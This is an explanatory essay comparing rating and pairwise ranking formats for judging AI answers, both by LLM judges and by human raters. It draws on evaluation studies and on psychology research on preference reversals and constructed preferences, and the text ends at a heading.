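Bansal and colleagues calculated the average difference between the two scores in pairs where one answer was rated higher. They found that the answers were closer in quality when the ratings and rankings conflicted.

| What the ranking did | GPT-3.5-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the same winner | 1.22 points | 1.58 points |
| Picked the opposite winner | 1.12 points | 1.28 points |
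| Gave a tie | 1.12 points | 1.29 points |

Two different whole-number scores must differ by at least 1 point, so an average difference of 1.12 means that at least 88% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's reversals involved a difference of exactly 1 point. Even when the formats agreed, at least 78% of the pairs differed by exactly 1 point, so GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely rated one answer as much better than the other.

The human rankings show a similar pattern. For each pair, the researchers scored a vote for the first answer as +1, a vote for the second as −1 and a tie as 0, then used the sum of the four votes to measure how clearly the workers favoured one answer. The average was 0.50 for consistent pairs and 0.36 for conflicting pairs. The researchers call this a "variation score", although a higher score means that the workers varied less.

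In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a question about how often an event happens, based on a sentence about a historical battle. One answer got scores of 6, 7 and 5, for an average of 6. The other got 7, 6 and 7, for an average that rounds to 7. Three other workers then ranked the answers and preferred the lower-rated one by two votes to one. If either of those two workers had voted the other way, the ranking would have matched the ratings.

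Random variation would produce this pattern even if the format had no effect. Chance is more likely to reverse a two-to-one vote than a unanimous one, and a one-point difference in scores than a larger one. The researchers suspect that raters also weigh qualities such as accuracy and coherence differently when two answers are close. Their figures are compatible with both explanations.

### How much conflict to expect from repetition alone

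Some verdicts change even when the format stays the same. In Yagubyan's data, a judge's verdict differed from its own majority verdict 13.6% of the time. The rate averaged 23.6% on about half of the 29 questions and 2.9% on the rest. These rates imply that two runs of the same ranking question would disagree about a fifth of the time, which is higher than 13.6% because either run can depart from the majority.

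This is a rough baseline from a small study by a single independent author, and it probably overstates the variation in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Yagubyan mostly used the default temperature of 1 and varied the order of the answers at random. At a temperature of 0, the 13.6% fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo at a temperature of 0 in their main experiment, and they recorded a tie whenever changing the order of the answers changed its choice. Random variation therefore probably explains only a small part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 58%.

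Ratings vary between runs too. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 AI judges score answers to 5,000 prompts ten times each, at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. Because most scores were near the top of the scale, a one-point change often created or broke a tie.

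In Yagubyan's experiment, both answers scored above 9 out of 10 on average, and the typical difference between them was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The judges still usually picked a winner when they ranked the answers. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice exaggerates very small differences.

That may be true of the pairs whose verdict kept changing. But each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on about three questions in ten, which looks more like a small, steady preference that the scores did not reflect. This is hard to check because the paper uses "A" both for a particular model's answer and for whichever answer came first.

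### Lower rates in later work

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured format conflicts with the same rule and got much lower rates. They used 10,800 pairs of answers and a five-point rating scale.

| AI judge | Conflict rate |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.35% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.75% |

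The paper describes the problem as the lower-scored answer winning the comparison, but its formula also counts cases where one method gives a tie and the other a winner. The rate of full reversals is therefore at most 23.32% and may be much lower.

GPT-3.5-Turbo had a conflict rate of 58% in one study and 24.35% in the other. The choice of answers probably explains more of this gap than any difference between the versions of the model the two teams used. Bansal and colleagues took all their answers from Alpaca-7B, so both answers in each pair came from the same small model. Wang and colleagues collected answers from models as strong as GPT-4o and as weak as Vicuna-7B, and they balanced the set so that every score level was equally common.

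Balancing the scores makes conflicts between ratings and rankings less likely. If each answer is equally likely to get any score from 1 to 5, 20% of pairs tie and 48% differ by at least 2 points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings of the Alpaca answers tied in 57.4% of pairs and rarely differed by more than 1 point.

The rating and ranking prompts were also better matched, since both asked the judge for a short explanation before its verdict and the ranking prompt allowed a tie. Wang and colleagues still recorded a tie when swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict, so answer order also produced some of the ties in their rankings.

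Developers rarely work with a set as balanced as the one used for the 23.32% figure, so that figure isn't a better estimate of some true conflict rate. They often compare several answers from one model, as in best-of-n, or answers from two models of similar strength. Conflicts are probably more common in both cases.

In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues used 120 questions from a difficult test set and asked judges about factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately. Llama-3.1-70B's average conflict rate across these three qualities was 52.20%, more than twice its rate in the main experiment. Two other judges, from the Qwen and Gemma families, had rates of 45.73% and 49.43%. The questions, answers and criteria all differed from the main experiment, so it's unclear which change mattered most. One plausible reason for the higher rates is that many answers are about equally coherent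 or factual, which leaves more close pairs.

The conflict rate also depends on which model is the judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model with further training in step-by-step reasoning, had about twice the conflict rate of Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge answers. Larger Llama models had fewer conflicts, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model had more than the 9-billion-parameter one.

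### Coarse scales

Girrbach and colleagues provide more direct evidence about ties by checking whether each judge gave a higher score to the answer that GPT-4 had preferred. This comparison changes both the rater and the format, so it can't isolate the effect of either, but it separates ties from reversals. The results below are for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

| | Scores from 1 to 5 | Scores from 1 to 10 |
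|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's choice scored higher | 50.1% | 61.2% |
| Both answers scored the same | 42.5% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4's choice scored lower | 7.4% | 11.7% |

The conflict rate on the five-point scale would be 49.9% under the strict rule that Bansal and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use, but the scores reversed GPT-4's choice on only 7.4% of the pairs. On the ten-point scale, the share of ties fell by about 15 percentage points. Most of the pairs that were no longer tied matched GPT-4's choice, but some became reversals, so the overall conflict rate fell while the reversal rate rose.

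Wang and colleagues also found fewer conflicts as they moved from a five-point to a ten-point and then a 100-point scale. The conflict rate therefore partly measures how coarse the rating scale is. A judge that never ranks the lower-rated answer first will still have a 40% conflict rate if it gives both answers the same score in 40% of pairs and always picks a winner when ranking.

### The same people in both formats

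None of these later conflict rates comes from human raters. In the closest study, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting judged 150 works on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist covered one of three types of painting, such as landscapes. They first scored every painting of that type from 1 to 5, rested for two days, and then compared the same paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

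The specialists agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Agreement was measured with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters rank the items in the same order and close to 0 when their orders are unrelated. It was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the ratings, and it was higher for the comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality.

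Part of that advantage may come from the extra work that went into the comparisons. Each specialist scored a painting once per quality but compared it with about 24 others, and the specialists spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons and 7 on ratings. Agreement is still higher for comparisons when measured one pair at a time, which removes the effect of the extra work. All five specialists in a group agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly, and on 28.7% when their preferences were inferred from their scores. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.373 for the comparisons and 0.306 for the scores.

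These figures measure how much people agree with each other within each format, so they can't be compared with the 60%. But they show that a group's ratings can be less consistent than its rankings, even when the same people give both. One reason is that people use rating scales differently. Some specialists gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81% of the time.

This could be a bigger problem in Bansal and colleagues' human data, because in their worked examples different workers apparently rated the two answers in a pair. If a generous worker rates one answer and a strict worker rates the other, the first can score higher without being better. Zhao and colleagues describe the earlier study as having used the same annotators for both formats, but this is true of GPT-3.5-Turbo and not of the human workers.

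In the painting study, specialists who saw a pair a second time gave the same verdict 78.3% to 93.3% of the time, depending on the specialist. Experts therefore changed 7–22% of their verdicts even within a single format, and a fair estimate of the format's effect would have to allow for that. Zhao and colleagues plan to release all the individual judgements, which would let other researchers calculate how often a person's ratings contradict their own rankings.

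## How side-by-side comparison changes a judgement

Ratings and rankings can conflict even if the rater's opinion of both answers stays the same, because a coarse scale can hide a preference that shows in a direct choice. But comparing two answers can also change the rater's opinion. It pushes the rater to pick a winner and draws attention to differences between the answers, including details the rater would hardly have noticed in either one alone.

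### Coarse scales

Wang and colleagues show how an AI judge's scores lose information. A language model gives every possible score a probability and, in the simplest setup, outputs the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. Both answers get a 4, although their weighted averages differ:

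$$A: 0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 5 = 4.4 \qquad B: 0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 3 = 3.6$$

If the judge then picks A in a direct comparison, the pair counts as a format conflict, even though the judge already slightly preferred A.

Wang and colleagues therefore asked for scores on a finer scale and used the weighted average instead of the most likely score. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the conflict rate fell by about a third, from 23.32% to 14.89%. Their method also uses probabilities to settle close comparisons, which may explain part of the drop.

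A finer scale only helps if the judge uses it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. On 7,000 pairs of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, the scores tied 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 compared the same answers directly, it called only 3.9% of the pairs a tie. So in at least 55.9% of pairs, GPT-5 gave both answers the same score but picked a winner when it compared them. The strict rule that Bansal and colleagues used counts these pairs as conflicts, which makes GPT-5's minimum conflict rate close to the 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model that scored on a much shorter scale.

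GPT-5 often had a real preference between these tied answers. The dataset included a reference score for each answer, and in 3,662 pairs GPT-5's scores tied but the reference scores differed. When GPT-5 chose directly between the answers in these pairs, its choices agreed with the reference scores 78.5% of the time, ranging from 66.3% when the reference scores were close to 94.1% when they were far apart.

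Choosing between two answers is easier than finding the best of four. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, comparing every pair worked worse than scoring each answer once, for both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

*Likert or Not* (2025) found a similar effect of the rating scale in a different task, judging how relevant documents are. Across 10 datasets and four models, scoring documents one at a time on an 11-step scale worked about as well as ranking whole lists. Earlier studies had underestimated how well single scores work, so some of the apparent advantage of comparison probably came from how those studies collected the scores.

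Coarse scales can't explain every conflict, though, because rounding can make a preference look like a tie but can't reverse it. If a rater's opinion stays the same, the answer they rated higher should never lose the comparison. The reversals in Bansal and colleagues' data must therefore come from random variation, disagreement between workers, or a real change in how raters judge.

### Pressure to pick a winner

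Asking which answer is better suggests that one of them is. If researchers also rule out or discourage ties, as Bansal and colleagues did, even a very weak preference can count as a win.

AI judges also avoid ties when they are free to declare them. Landesberg's prompt allowed a tie, yet GPT-5 picked a winner in at least three-fifths of the pairs where both its own scores and the reference scores were equal. (Landesberg doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the others.)

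It is hard to tell whether such a win reflects a better answer. Yagubyan argues that it often doesn't, partly because the two sets of answers did not differ significantly in score. But that test covers all 29 questions together. If each model answered half of the questions better, their averages could still be equal, and the judge would be right to pick a winner every time. However, a judge can also make the same choice every time because of something irrelevant, such as a confident tone.

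### Attention to differences

Bansal and colleagues ran a small extra experiment that separates the effect of seeing both answers from the effect of having to choose between them. Raters saw two answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. Raters had given the original scores to one answer at a time. The rankings implied by the two sets of scores conflicted on 58% of 500 pairs.

Both sets used the same seven-point scale, and raters didn't have to pick a winner, so neither switching from scores to choices nor being forced to choose can explain the conflict. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters focus on different qualities when they see two answers at once.

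The experiment has no baseline for random variation, though, because the researchers didn't check how often the original scores would conflict with a second round of single scores. The paper also doesn't say how often the new scores tied, or whether people or GPT-3.5-Turbo gave them. A baseline matters because two unrelated sets of scores, each with as many ties as GPT-3.5-Turbo's original ones, would also conflict on 58% of pairs.

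The written explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected from human raters give a better idea of what side-by-side comparison might change. In one task, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question using the word "peeling". The question had to be 15 to 30 words long, name PersonX and PersonY once each, and have PersonX as its only sensible answer.

Both answers failed, and neither contained a blank. The first asked which of two people was better at peeling oranges and added that PersonX should be considered the expert. The second told a longer story in which PersonX peels an orange, PersonY asks for a sip of juice, and PersonX eventually gives in.

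Three people compared the answers, and two preferred the story. One said it made more sense, and the other called it a riddle and said the first answer was "kind of boring in comparison". The third preferred the first answer because the story gave away its own solution.

Six other people each rated one of the answers. The first answer got 4, 4 and 5, mostly because it followed some of the instructions. The story got 2, 1 and 2, and its raters listed the rules it broke, including the word limit and the one about repeated names. Rating a single answer apparently led people to check it against the instructions, while comparing the two made it easier to notice that one was duller.

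This is only one example, and the reversal depended on a two-to-one vote by people who hadn't given the ratings. In their abstract, Bansal and colleagues describe an opposite case, in which raters rewarded a denser answer and rankers preferred accuracy. The examples therefore don't show that either format always favours accuracy or style.

People's explanations suggest that comparing answers makes them look for differences. In another example, where both formats produced the same winner, the people who ranked the answers wrote longer explanations and analysed the differences in more detail. Most people who rated the good answer just said that it followed the instruction.

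A third answer can affect how an AI judge compares the other two. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, then replaced one. The larger model reversed its order of the two unchanged answers in 7.1% of cases when the replaced answer came last and in 13.5% when it came first. The smaller model did so in 10.5% and 17.0% of cases. These figures lack a baseline for random variation, so some of the reversals may be due to chance.

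### Assertive, wordy and flattering answers

In their main experiments, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether comparing answers side by side makes AI judges more sensitive to style. The judges were four open models, two small (Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B) and two large (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B). Each judge rated single answers from 1 to 7 and compared pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed.

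The first dataset was MT-Bench, with answers from six 2023 models. The researchers recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer in an assertive, wordy or flattering style. The rewrite was supposed to keep every factual claim, including the false ones. For example, one answer wrongly said that 15 people had got on a bus, and the assertive version called this "indisputable". The researchers counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

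The second dataset had 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules, such as using bullet points or including a certain keyword. The judges had to consider only how well an answer followed the rules. The researchers paired answers that followed all three rules with rewrites that were supposed to follow them equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie.

| AI judge | Flips on MT-Bench, ratings | Flips on MT-Bench, rankings | Ties on equal answers, ratings | Ties on equal answers, rankings |
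|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, the rewrites flipped about 35% of rankings and 9% of ratings. For equal answers, ratings tied 85–93% of the time, while rankings tied only 2–7% of the time. Larger judges were no more resistant to the rewrites than smaller ones.

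Style may not explain all of the 35%. The three styles are very different, yet their average flip rates for rankings were almost the same: 35.5% for assertive, 35.2% for wordy and 34.9% for flattering answers. Rewriting an answer in any style might have changed many verdicts, especially because a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, was rewriting answers from much weaker models. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have tested this.

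Bansal and colleagues found no preference for longer answers in their data, where the winning and losing answers in human rankings both averaged 49.5 words. But they compared different answers to the same prompt, while Tripathi and colleagues compared versions of the same answer, so style was almost the only difference to notice.

### Robust or just less sensitive

The results in the table could mean either that style doesn't affect ratings or that ratings don't reflect small differences of any kind. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that ratings are more robust than rankings, but a judge that gave every answer a 6 would also appear perfectly robust in both experiments. It would score every pair of equal answers as a tie, and no rewrite would change its verdict.

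Ratings probably miss some differences. If a rewrite raises the losing answer's rating just enough to create a tie, the researchers don't count it as a flip. The paper also reports that identical scores were very common, although it describes each rating as a probability-weighted average, which should almost never produce them. The researchers presumably rounded the averages, which would hide small effects of both style and quality.

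Some of the "equal" answers may not have been equal either. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks about the Arctic climate and forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original answer obeys this rule, but the assertive version breaks it by calling the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart", so a tie would be a mistake. If many pairs were like this, the high tie rate for ratings would partly be due to judges missing broken rules.

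The researchers also tested pairs of answers that differed in quality. In each pair, one answer followed all three formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. The researchers then made only the worse answer more assertive. The two large judges rated and ranked these pairs, and the researchers counted a verdict as correct if it put the better answer first.

Without the assertive rewrite, both ratings and rankings usually identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. With the rewrite, the rankings became much less accurate, mainly when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, while the ratings stayed about as accurate as before.

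This is much better evidence for robustness. A judge that gave every answer the same score would have failed the test completely. Rounding can't explain the result either, if the ratings were right on pairs that the rankings got wrong. If the confident tone had swayed the judges equally in both formats, enough to put the worse answer ahead, rounding could have turned the wrong order into a tie but not into the right order. On those pairs, the judges must have given tone less weight, or the rules more, when they saw one answer at a time. This seems to have happened at least some of the time, since Tripathi and colleagues describe the ratings as more reliable than the rankings in this test.

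The test doesn't show that ratings can detect small differences in quality, because even the mildest flawed answer broke one of three explicit rules. A judge can check such rules without seeing another answer, but qualities like insight or humour are harder to judge that way. The test also covered only the assertive style and two models from 2024.

A stable ranking of models can still be wrong, as another experiment by Tripathi and colleagues shows. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo score, which is based on wins and losses, and then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. These models rose sharply in the ranking when judges compared answers and less when judges rated them. Ratings were harder to manipulate here, but they apparently also failed to identify the best model, because they had placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the three lowest.

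Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested both formats on pairs of answers with known human preferences. They used ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 pairs from LLMBar in which one answer looks good but doesn't do what the prompt asked. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human preference.

| AI judge | Ordinary pairs, ratings | Ordinary pairs, rankings | Misleading pairs, ratings | Misleading pairs, rankings |
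|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

Four of the judges did better with rankings on ordinary pairs but with ratings on misleading ones. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with ratings on both. The contrast between ordinary and misleading pairs is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Jeong and colleagues used whole-number ratings for the ordinary pairs and probability-weighted averages for the misleading ones. Whole numbers would have produced more ties, making ratings look worse on the ordinary pairs.

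When judges chose the worse answer, they had often noticed its flaws. Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the worse answer's flaws.

Having judges assess each answer separately before comparing the two raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%. When it wrote the same kind of assessments with both answers in view, its accuracy was only 37.6%, so the improvement came from reading the answers separately, not from the extra reasoning. GPT-4o scored 86.2% with either method, barely above its 85.9% without assessments.

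## Whether raters hold the preference before they are asked

A rater may give one answer a higher score but pick the other in a direct comparison. Asking which verdict shows the rater's real preference assumes that the rater had one before being asked. Psychologists have doubted this assumption for more than fifty years, partly because people contradict themselves even about simple bets.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

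Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94).

The students first chose the bet they would rather play in each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the safe bet 51% of the time, but put the higher price on the risky bet 88% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 set a higher price on the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

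Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. The students also rated how strongly they preferred their chosen bet, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Those who chose the safe bet averaged 3.10 when they later contradicted themselves and 3.06 when they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random error could explain the result. Suppose each student has one true preference, which is for the safe bet with probability $p$. The student reports the opposite by mistake with probability $r$ when choosing and $s$ when pricing. The two kinds of reversal should then occur at these rates:

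$$\text{choose safe, price risky higher} = p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$$

$$\text{choose risky, price safe higher} = pr(1-s) + (1-p)(1-r)s$$

No value of $p$ fits the results exactly. The closest is 0.5, which would make the two rates equal however often people make mistakes, but the actual rates were 42.5% and 3.1%. Nearly all of these reversals went in the same direction, whereas random error would produce reversals in both.

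In a smaller experiment, 14 students played for real money and answered every question three times. Eleven of them still showed the reversal at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic published an interview transcript in which one student chose the safe bet all three times, priced it at 400 points all three times, and priced the risky bet at 500, 650 and 550. His answers were steady within each format, but his choices contradicted his prices.

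A student can lose points through such a contradiction. With the last of those prices, an experimenter could sell the student the risky bet for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. When the researchers interviewed the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about this trick, and two refused to change anything.

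Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and lowering it, usually by too little. People have no such starting point when they choose between bets. In another of their experiments, with 66 students, the size of the possible loss affected only choices, and the size of the prize affected only prices. One student said his view of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

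Preference reversals have proved hard to remove. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found them among customers of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes how two economists set out to discredit the finding. They tested 13 possible flaws in the original experiments, including that people may behave oddly around psychologists, and still found reversals. Later experiments eliminated them, but only in markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbot answers usually don't find out when two of their verdicts conflict, and are not penalised for the inconsistency.

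These experiments don't show how often ratings and rankings of AI answers should conflict, because the researchers designed the bets to cause reversals. The researchers also compared choices with prices, not ratings. In their earlier work, ratings of how attractive a bet was behaved much like choices, since both depended mainly on the chance of winning. Part of the effect comes from prizes and prices both being in dollars. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners. A score from 1 to 7 doesn't share a unit with any one quality of an answer.

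### Different weights in different formats

Contingent weighting is the idea that people give the same qualities different weight depending on how they are asked. It is named after a 1988 paper by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, which compared choosing with matching. In matching, a person fills in a missing number to make two options equally good. For example, someone might see the accuracy of two typists and the speed of one, then decide how fast the other must be to be equally good.

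In a matching task, people adjust the description of one typist until that typist seems as good as another, so they should have no reason to favour either. But when people choose between such options, they tend to pick the one that is better on the quality they consider most important. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, a follow-up study, found that this quality influences ratings more than matching, but less than choices.

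This suggests that if raters of AI answers care most about accuracy, the more accurate answer should win more often in rankings than in ratings. Accuracy counted for more in the ranking in the example from Bansal and colleagues' abstract, but the instructions counted for more in the ratings in their "peeling" example. Two examples are too few to show whether the pattern holds in general.

Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to rate gambles and to name buying prices for them, and got results that contingent weighting could not explain. They suggest that people combine the same information differently for each task, rather than just changing the weights. On either account, people can have stable values and still contradict themselves.

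### Two dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the type of response the same and changed only whether people saw the options together. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover.

Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 on average for the smaller, intact one and $20 for the larger, torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The number looks small once they see a dictionary with twice as many.

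Hsee calls a quality "hard to evaluate independently" if people can't tell how good a given value is without a comparison. His hypothesis is that such qualities count for more when people see the options side by side, and that easily judged qualities count for more when they see one option alone. He tested this with two job candidates who used an invented programming language called KY. Students were much more confident that they knew what a grade average meant than what writing a certain number of KY programs meant. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average salaries offered:

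| Candidate | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The gap between the candidates was statistically weak when students saw them together, and so was the gap between the dictionaries when students saw them separately. But in both studies, the change from one condition to the other was much too large to be due to chance.

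Hsee's experiments are closer than the bets to how people rate AI answers. Hsee and colleagues distinguish the evaluation scale (the kind of response, such as a price or a choice) from the evaluation mode (whether people see the options together or separately). Switching from ratings to rankings changes both. Bansal and colleagues changed only the mode, as Hsee did, when they had raters score two answers shown together. These scores often conflicted with the scores raters gave when they saw each answer separately.

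The evaluation mode may matter for gambles too. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones both when choosing and when setting prices, so the usual preference reversal disappeared.

If Hsee's hypothesis holds for AI answers, a broken word limit should matter more in ratings, and completeness or wit should matter more in rankings. The "peeling" example fits this pattern. The difference may be smaller in practice than in Hsee's studies. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who judges several options in a row can remember the earlier ones and compare, so a rater doesn't really see the last of fifty answers alone.

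### Four explanations for a format conflict

Slovic illustrates the debate with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". The third umpire represents constructed preference, the idea that people form a preference while answering a question and that how the question is asked shapes that preference.

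A format conflict could also have simpler causes. The table lists four possible explanations and the results that each one predicts.

| Explanation | Same question asked twice | Same rater in both formats | Direction of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error around one stable preference | Some verdicts change, mostly on close pairs | Conflicts are about as common as changes on repetition | None |
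| Stable values that each format weights differently | Few verdicts change | Many more conflicts than repetition produces | Towards the qualities that the format emphasises |
| A preference formed during the task | Verdicts are steady only if the wording, order and other answers stay the same | Conflicts are common | Towards whatever the situation makes noticeable |
| No preference | Verdicts change often, even on identical questions | The two verdicts are almost unrelated | None, apart from habits such as picking the first answer |

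The first two tests work best together. Suppose a rater has to pick one of two answers and goes against their own preference 10% of the time in each format. Two verdicts on the same pair will then differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, whether they come from the same format or different ones. If the formats conflict on 40% of pairs, random error can't fully explain the difference.

The second and third explanations are harder to tell apart, because both predict that conflicts will lean in a particular direction. Researchers can separate them by keeping the format the same and changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or a third answer. A rater with stable values should give the same verdict, while a rater forming a preference on the spot may not.

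Researchers have run all of these tests on judgements of AI answers, but mostly with AI judges. They have had AI judges answer the same questions repeatedly and judge the same pairs in both formats. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the style of answers to test the direction of the changes, and found that the rewrites swayed rankings more than ratings. Together, these results are evidence against random error being the only reason AI judges' answers change.

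Much less is known about human raters. The drug discovery study gave them duplicate questions, but Bansal and colleagues used different people for each format. Zhao and colleagues had specialists judge in both formats, but the specialists were judging paintings.

The existing human data can't test whether reversals favour one kind of answer either. The labels in Bansal and colleagues' table, "first" and "second", are arbitrary, so reversals would be about equally common both ways even if every one favoured the livelier answer. The similar rates in the table therefore don't show that the reversals were random error. A test needs labels that describe the options, like "safe" and "risky" for the bets.

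### When the same person gives different scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether human judgements reflect preferences at all before training on them. They divide judgements into four types and recommend treating each differently.

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but answers anyway, because the task requires it. Developers should drop these answers or give them less weight.
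- A constructed preference is an opinion formed on the spot, which may change with the context. It still carries some information, but developers should ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution.
- A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing question or a careless rater. Developers should fix the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference stays much the same across occasions and wordings, and developers can train on it.

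The idea of a non-attitude comes from a 1964 study of political opinions. When people answered the same survey questions again months later, their answers on several issues were only weakly related to their earlier ones. Surveys that add an "I don't know" option also get very different results, which suggests that many people choose an opinion only because they have to.

To tell the types apart, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating questions, rewording them, changing the order of the options, and checking whether a person's answers to related questions fit together. But if one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass all these checks even though they are answering different questions.

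The researchers then looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they scored the harmfulness of prompts alone, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to measure how similar the texts were, and counted an inconsistency when one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points.

In PRISM, this happened in 136 of 683 cases (19.9%). In 44 of the 136, the person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

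The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and one as an unsettled but genuine preference. They started from scores that were already inconsistent, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't apply to PRISM scores as a whole. The classification also depends heavily on the topic. An unstable score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, while an unstable score for a controversial answer counts as a constructed preference. The finding that greetings produced only non-attitudes is therefore largely a result of the definitions.

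Based on Hsee's work, we would also expect the person to score the same greeting differently if they saw it next to a better answer one day and a worse one another day.

PluriHarms reports inconsistencies in 240 of 673 cases (35.7%), but this figure is hard to interpret. The cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, which account for 392 cases, the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm score, so a difference of 15 points may be correct.

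The other three pairs, with 281 cases, are a better test because the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent. In 29.2% of these cases, the two scores differed by more than 15 points, and in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The paper's breakdown of the PluriHarms cases implies that at least 368 differed by more than 15 points, not 240. For PRISM, the paper reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 cases. If 80% of these differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by more than 58 points on average, far above the 35 points for identical answers. The examples are still striking, but the overall rates need checking.

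### The 18.6%

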